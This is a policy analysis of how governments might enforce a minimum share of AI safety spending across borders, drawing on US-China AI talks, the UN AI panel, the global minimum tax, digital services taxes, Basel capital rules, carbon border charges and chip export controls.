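In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue has meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can set binding rules. The panel must not prescribe policy in its reports, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

The United States has resisted even this. A month after the vote, its representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, but the assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. China has supported a larger role for the UN and in July 2025 proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

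The panel's experts could still help with a spending-share rule by agreeing on a list of safety research, which governments could use without accepting any authority over their developers. A binding rule is much more likely to start with the United States and China, because the assembly can't expect American companies to follow a rule it passed over their government's opposition.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

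The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

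Contacts resumed in 2026, and Trump and Xi met three times between May and November.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A decision to start official talks |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in any major military action, by the American account |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the September dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

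The race example would predict these measures, because neither country falls behind by reporting an accident or keeping an officer in charge of a weapon. Bessent likewise said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

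Chip export controls, the hardest subject, have so far stayed outside the talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept them out of their September proposal for an alert system. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. Any agreement on a share of compute would bring the dispute into the talks, because China would be promising part of a supply of compute that the United States was trying to shrink.

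An agreement on safety spending could begin with the testing exchange that Bessent described. If each side showed the other how it tests for dangerous abilities, they would have some agreed examples of safety work and could later ask how much each country's developers spend on it. Sharing this information would reveal far less than laboratory inspections, and neither side would have to slow its AI development.

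Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will leave them less time for other topics, because their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

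## Enforcing the rule across borders

If the United States or China stayed out of an agreement on AI safety spending, other governments could still try to bind the companies based there. Governments already do something like this in tax, banking and carbon emissions.

| Tool | What the company owes | How it reaches foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum tax | At least 15% of profit in each country | Another country collects what the first one leaves |
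| Digital services taxes | Often 2–3% of local revenue | The customer's country charges the seller |
| EU supervisory fee | Up to 0.05% of worldwide profit | Any platform with enough European users must pay |
| Basel accords | Capital worth at least 8% of risk-weighted assets | Each home regulator applies a shared standard |
| EU carbon border charge | The EU carbon price, less any paid abroad | The importer pays |

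### Collecting what another country leaves untaxed

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, covers multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the past four years. Suppose such a group has its headquarters in country A and earns $1 billion of profit through a subsidiary in country B, which taxes that profit at 9%, or $90 million. At the 15% minimum rate, the tax would be $150 million, so the group owes a top-up of $60 million.

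Country B can collect the $60 million itself by adopting a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, country A can collect it from the parent company. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the $60 million according to their shares of its employees and physical assets.

The actual top-up would be a little lower, because the rules exempt some profit. Once a transition period ends, the exempt amount will equal 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of equipment. If the subsidiary had $200 million in payroll and $400 million in equipment, $30 million of its profit would be exempt and the top-up would fall to $58.2 million.

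No country has to adopt these rules, according to the OECD (2025), but members of the agreement accept that others may apply them. This gives country B a strong reason to join. Its 9% rate no longer saves the company much, since the company pays 15% anyway, and by staying out country B gives $60 million to another country's treasury.

Ireland, long known for its 12.5% corporate tax rate, has adopted a domestic top-up tax. It expects the tax to raise €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. The top-up tax is a good example of the terms Barrett recommended, which change what a government gains by joining an agreement.

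Speck also asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead of low rates. Country B could collect the $60 million and hand it back as a grant. The OECD is working on rules against such refunds. Since January, however, it has let countries offer more incentives for real investment, up to a limit based on payroll or equipment. An AI rule would have the same weakness if a government made its developers use 25% of their compute for safety and then gave them cheap electricity to make up for it.

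### How American companies got their exemption

President Trump withdrew the United States from the minimum tax by executive order in January 2025. Congress then considered a retaliatory measure, section 899, which would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. On 28 June 2025 the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, agreed to exclude American corporate groups from the parts of the tax that reach across borders (G7, 2025). The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial".

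In January 2026 the 147 countries and territories in the wider agreement accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) calls it a foundation for stability. The US Treasury described it more bluntly in the title of its statement, *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*.

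From 2026, neither a foreign parent company's country nor a third country can collect top-ups from a group headquartered in the United States, but the country where the group earns the profit still can. In the example, country B could collect its $60 million from an American group, and if it chose not to, no other foreign country could.

The exemption has conditions, which the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out. The home country must:

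- tax company profits at 20% or more, and have a minimum tax of at least 15% on a large part of the profits that companies report in their accounts;
- tax its companies' foreign profits broadly, with safeguards against profit shifting;
- show no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall, either at home or abroad;
- give companies credit for the domestic top-ups they pay in other countries.

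The test covers a country's companies as a whole, so a single company may pay less than 15%. The home country must report any major change to its tax law within three months, and members will review the arrangement by 2029. In January the United States was the only country that qualified, according to the accounting firm EY (2026), and American groups still had to follow the full rules for 2024 and 2025. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

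Some American critics think the United States conceded too much for its exemption. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the conditions tie future Congresses to present tax rules. Zorka Milin, who co-directs a coalition that campaigns for stricter taxation, makes a different criticism in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, saying that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. This seems fair, since domestic top-up taxes still apply to everyone but governments gave up the backstop against the United States, which has many of the largest multinationals.

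An AI agreement could copy the equivalence test. Other governments could exempt American developers if American law required a similar amount of safety spending, with notice of changes and a review after a few years. The US government might accept this more readily than a foreign charge, but it has no such spending law today and would need to pass one.

### A top-up for missing safety spending

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue must spend 5% of it, or $2.5 billion, on safety, and spends only $1 billion. Its home government could collect the missing $1.5 billion. If it didn't, each country where the developer has customers could collect a share proportional to the developer's sales there. A country with 10% of the sales would get $150 million.

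The developer would then save no money by cutting its safety work, because it would pay $2.5 billion either way. The strongest argument for copying the minimum tax is that the developer's home government would also have a reason to enforce the rule, since otherwise other countries would collect the money.

If only countries with 40% of the sales took part, they would collect $600 million of the $1.5 billion shortfall, and the developer would keep $900 million. The minimum tax avoids this by letting the participating countries divide the whole shortfall. Under that method, a country with 10% of the sales would collect a quarter of the shortfall, or $375 million. The participating countries would collect the full amount, but this looks much more like one country taxing business done in another.

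A shortfall in safety spending would be harder to measure than unpaid tax, which authorities can check from their own receipts and a company's audited accounts. If every participating country checked the spending itself, a developer might have to show its secrets to a dozen governments. A single auditor that they all trusted would be better.

The minimum tax also leaves out the organizations that an AI rule would most need to reach. It doesn't apply to companies with no foreign presence or to government entities, as the OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* explains, though it does cover commercial groups that a government owns. A safety top-up built on the same rules would therefore miss both a state laboratory and a Chinese developer that operated only at home.

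Some researchers want to extend the minimum tax itself to AI. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests raising the rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%. By its rough estimate, this would bring in at least $400 billion a year, though it acknowledges that tax experts will doubt the plan is feasible. A tax on profit would also miss loss-making developers, and the proposal doesn't reserve the money for safety.

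### Taxes on digital revenue

A digital services tax applies to the revenue a company earns from users in one country, so the government doesn't need to work out the company's profits. France has charged 3% since 2019 and Britain 2% since 2020. Both taxes apply to large companies even if they have little physical presence in the country.

Digital services taxes mostly cover advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so a government would usually need a new law to tax access to an AI model. At 3%, a developer with $2 billion of French sales would owe $60 million. Collection is practical because foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers already have to identify each customer's country to pay value-added tax.

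The main obstacle is resistance from Washington, because most of the companies that would pay are American. Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in 2024 and backdated it to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw it (EY, *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax*). The talks then resumed. Canada gave up an expected C$7.2 billion in revenue over five years because it had much more to lose in trade with the United States.

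In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from any country that taxed American digital services (ABC News, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, 2026). The threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the EU refused to back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). Trump wrote that the tariff would override any trade deal.

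Trump may not be able to carry out such a threat quickly, because the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February (Swanson and Smialek, 2026, *Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes*). But the government can still use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation, and it has already investigated the digital taxes of France, Austria, Spain and Italy. In November 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative made section 301 findings against 14 economies over manufacturing (USTR, 2026).

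Countries have since asked the OECD to plan more work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. A charge on developers that spend too little on safety might be easier to defend than an ordinary digital tax, because developers could avoid it by doing the safety work. American officials, who threatened countries that supported the shipping levy, would probably still treat the charge as a tax on American companies.

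### The EU's fee for supervision

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates the yearly cost and divides it among them, mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the year before.

A platform that made a loss pays no fee, and profitable ones cover its share. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees partly for this reason. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, but it should have adopted a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments could examine.

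The court didn't object to the fee itself. It left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the procedure, and the companies got no immediate refund.

An AI safety law would be open to the same kind of challenge. If a regulator could change how it counted chip-hours by sending a letter to one developer, that developer would have a good case. The law should set the method for calculating the base, or specify who may set it.

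A fee like this could pay for auditors but not for a safety programme. The total for all platforms has been tens of millions of euros a year. A company with $10 billion in profit would pay at most $5 million.

### A common percentage for banks

The Basel accords are the best precedent for governments applying a shared percentage to private companies. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, agreed in 1988 that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders would lose before depositors lost any, and riskier loans count for more in the asset total.

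Under the 1988 weights, mortgages counted at 50% and business loans at 100%. A bank with $60 billion in mortgages and $40 billion in business loans therefore had a base of $70 billion and needed $5.6 billion in capital.

More than 100 countries have written the Basel standard for bank capital into their own laws, although the Basel accords aren't treaties and the Basel Committee can't fine anyone. The United States and China are both members of the committee, so they already apply an internationally agreed percentage to their own banks.

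Market access helped persuade countries to adopt a common capital standard for banks. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard, before the rest of the committee had agreed. Banks from Japan and continental Europe needed to do business in New York and London, so their governments had a strong reason to accept a similar rule. An AI standard that the United States and China set together could attract other countries in the same way, more strongly than one that Europe set alone.

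In peer reviews, teams of regulators from other countries compare each member's law with the standard, and the committee publishes a grade. It rated China "compliant" in 2013. In 2014 it rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU got that grade mainly because of how its law treated some loans and risks. It faced no penalty and kept several of its exceptions.

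Large members have also delayed the latest standards, which the committee agreed on in 2017 and planned to start in 2022. The EU applied most of them in 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks until 2027. Britain chose to start in 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by 19%, lowered that to 9% a year later after heavy lobbying, and had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

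Banks also found a way to shrink the base. From the mid-2000s regulators let large banks estimate risk with their own models, and different banks' models produced very different estimates for the same loans. If the bank in the example used a model that cut its risk-weighted assets from $70 billion to $40 billion, it would need only $3.2 billion in capital. The 2017 standards limit this by requiring a bank to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated by the standard method. For this bank the minimum is $50.75 billion, which requires $4.06 billion in capital.

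An AI agreement could use a similar limit. Developers could classify their own work, but an auditor would also calculate their safety spending using a simple standard list. A developer's own total could exceed the auditor's by only a fixed amount.

Judging by the Basel accords, a common percentage can spread widely without a treaty and last for decades, but it won't necessarily stay strict. Governments also have a reason to enforce banking rules that doesn't apply to AI rules, since a government that lets its banks run short of capital may have to rescue them with public money.

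### Border charges and climate clubs

The EU's carbon border charge makes importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel, cement and aluminium, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. Suppose producing a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions. If the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of emissions and the producer has paid €20 per tonne at home, the importer owes 2 × €60, or €120.

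The EU began phasing in the charge in January 2026. Importers will owe only about 2.5% of the full amount for 2026, or €3 in this example, and won't owe the full amount until 2034. As with the minimum tax, a foreign government can keep the money by charging its own companies first. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned to do so for years, so the EU's charge was only part of the reason.

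A border charge on AI would be harder to calculate, because an answer from an AI model doesn't contain a measurable amount of safety research. The charge would have to be based on the developer's whole safety budget.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would adopt the same minimum carbon price and put a flat tariff on everything they imported from non-members, however clean the goods were. He tested this in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined only if it benefited.

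Without a tariff, the club collapsed and countries made almost no extra emission cuts. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside, because paying the tariff was cheaper than cutting emissions. By the same reasoning, a club could enforce a 5% safety floor with much smaller penalties than a 25% floor would need.

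Nordhaus assumed in his model that countries outside the club wouldn't retaliate, and he recognised that governments would have to change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The assumption is a serious weakness when the model is applied to AI. His tariffs were at most 10%, and in 2026 the United States threatened tariffs of 100% over a tax of a few per cent on some digital revenue. A club that included the United States from the start could credibly threaten other countries, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with their trade limits, but a club formed against the United States probably couldn't.

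### Access to customers and fines on turnover

A government can also bar a developer from selling in its market until the developer complies. Italy did this to OpenAI in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added age checks and clearer privacy information, and returned in about four weeks.

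Whether a developer complies with a market's spending rule or leaves that market depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue already spends $1.2 billion on safety. If Europe required it to spend at least 5% of that revenue on safety, it would have to spend another $1.3 billion. Europe provides $7.5 billion of its revenue, and half of that remains after the cost of serving customers. The developer would lose $3.75 billion by leaving, which is more than the $1.3 billion cost of complying, so it would comply.

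A rule requiring developers to use at least 25% of their compute for safety might lead the developer to leave Europe. If its compute costs $30 billion a year and safety uses 4% of it, buying the missing 21% would cost $6.3 billion, more than it would lose by leaving. But if Japan, Britain and other countries with another $7.5 billion of its sales adopted the rule too, leaving all these markets would cost it $7.5 billion, so it would stay.

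Instead of complying fully or leaving a strict market, a developer can sell an older model there and release its newest elsewhere. Meta withheld some of its image-reading Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. A safety floor should therefore apply to everything the developer does, not only to the models it sells locally, although governments would then be claiming even more authority over foreign companies.

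Fines are a milder penalty than a ban. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission can impose from August 2026. Because the limit is based on worldwide turnover, a developer can't reduce the fine by moving sales to another subsidiary. But the limit has to exceed what a developer saves by breaking the rule. A developer with $50 billion in turnover that entirely ignored a 5% spending floor would save $2.5 billion a year, while the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. The regulator would need a higher limit, repeated fines or the power to remove the model from sale.

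Fines have also provoked the US government. In July 2026, Trump said the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices over billions of dollars in what he called unfair fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

### Control of the chip supply

Restricting chip supplies would put more pressure on developers, because they need chips whether or not they sell anything. Most advanced AI chips use American designs, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them with Dutch machines from ASML. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory these chips use. In principle, any of these countries could bar its companies from supplying developers that ignored a safety rule.

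In practice the United States has the most control over access to advanced chips. Since 2022 it has restricted their sale to China, and its rules cover foreign products made with American technology. It has also been willing to allow some sales in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. That December President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share.

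These payments show that a government can attach a percentage to chip sales. They were unrelated to safety, but a licence could require the buyer to use a quarter of the chips' running time for safety research. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would go further and reserve advanced chips for countries with certified AI regulation. Under either idea, someone would still have to check how the chips are used after delivery.

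A threat to cut off chips also becomes less effective the more it is used. Chinese developers that already face tight export controls have less to lose from another restriction, and the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. An offer to relax the controls would therefore probably get more from Beijing than a threat to tighten them. But Washington would find this offer hard to make, because the extra chips would help Chinese capability research as well as safety work.

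China can retaliate by restricting its own exports. In October 2025 it announced broad new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended the limits weeks later as part of a truce with the United States.

### American companies, Chinese companies and state laboratories

These measures would have very different effects on a company that sells worldwide, a company that gives its models away and a laboratory that sells nothing.

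| Lever | American company | Chinese company | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on foreign sales | Easy to collect, but Washington may retaliate | Raises little if its models are cheap or free | No effect |
| Fines and market access | Strong if several large markets act together | Moderate if it wants foreign customers | No effect |
| Chip supply | Needs American consent | Partial, and already in use | Partial, if it depends on foreign chips |
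| Peer review | Useful if its government takes part | Useful if its government takes part | Weak, because secrecy limits the review |

American companies have the most foreign customers to lose, so foreign governments have power over them as long as they act together. The companies' main protection is the US government, and Canada gave way within days when it faced that government alone. The EU has a much larger market and has so far been more willing to resist, so a group of countries that included the EU would have the best chance of enforcing the rule. Exempting any developer whose home country had an equivalent rule would also help, because American companies that wanted to keep foreign customers might then lobby Congress for one. China has little such power over the leading American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

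A Chinese company that publishes its models is harder to reach. In January 2025, after DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law didn't apply to it, Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the R1 model and run it on their own machines. European regulators could instead put the duty on cloud companies that host such models, since those companies have offices and money in Europe. The developer would lose some business partners, but if it earned nothing from the hosted copies, it would have little reason to spend more on safety. The Chinese government could change the developer's behaviour much faster, as it did with the factories that made illegal CFC-11.

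A state laboratory has no customers to lose, no foreign profits to tax and no turnover on which to base a fine. Restricting its supply of chips is the only way to pressure it directly, and this works poorly if it can use domestic chips, smuggle in foreign ones or take them from private companies in the same country. If the laboratory belonged to the American government, other countries could hardly pressure it at all. They would have to offer something its government wanted, such as matching limits on their own laboratories.
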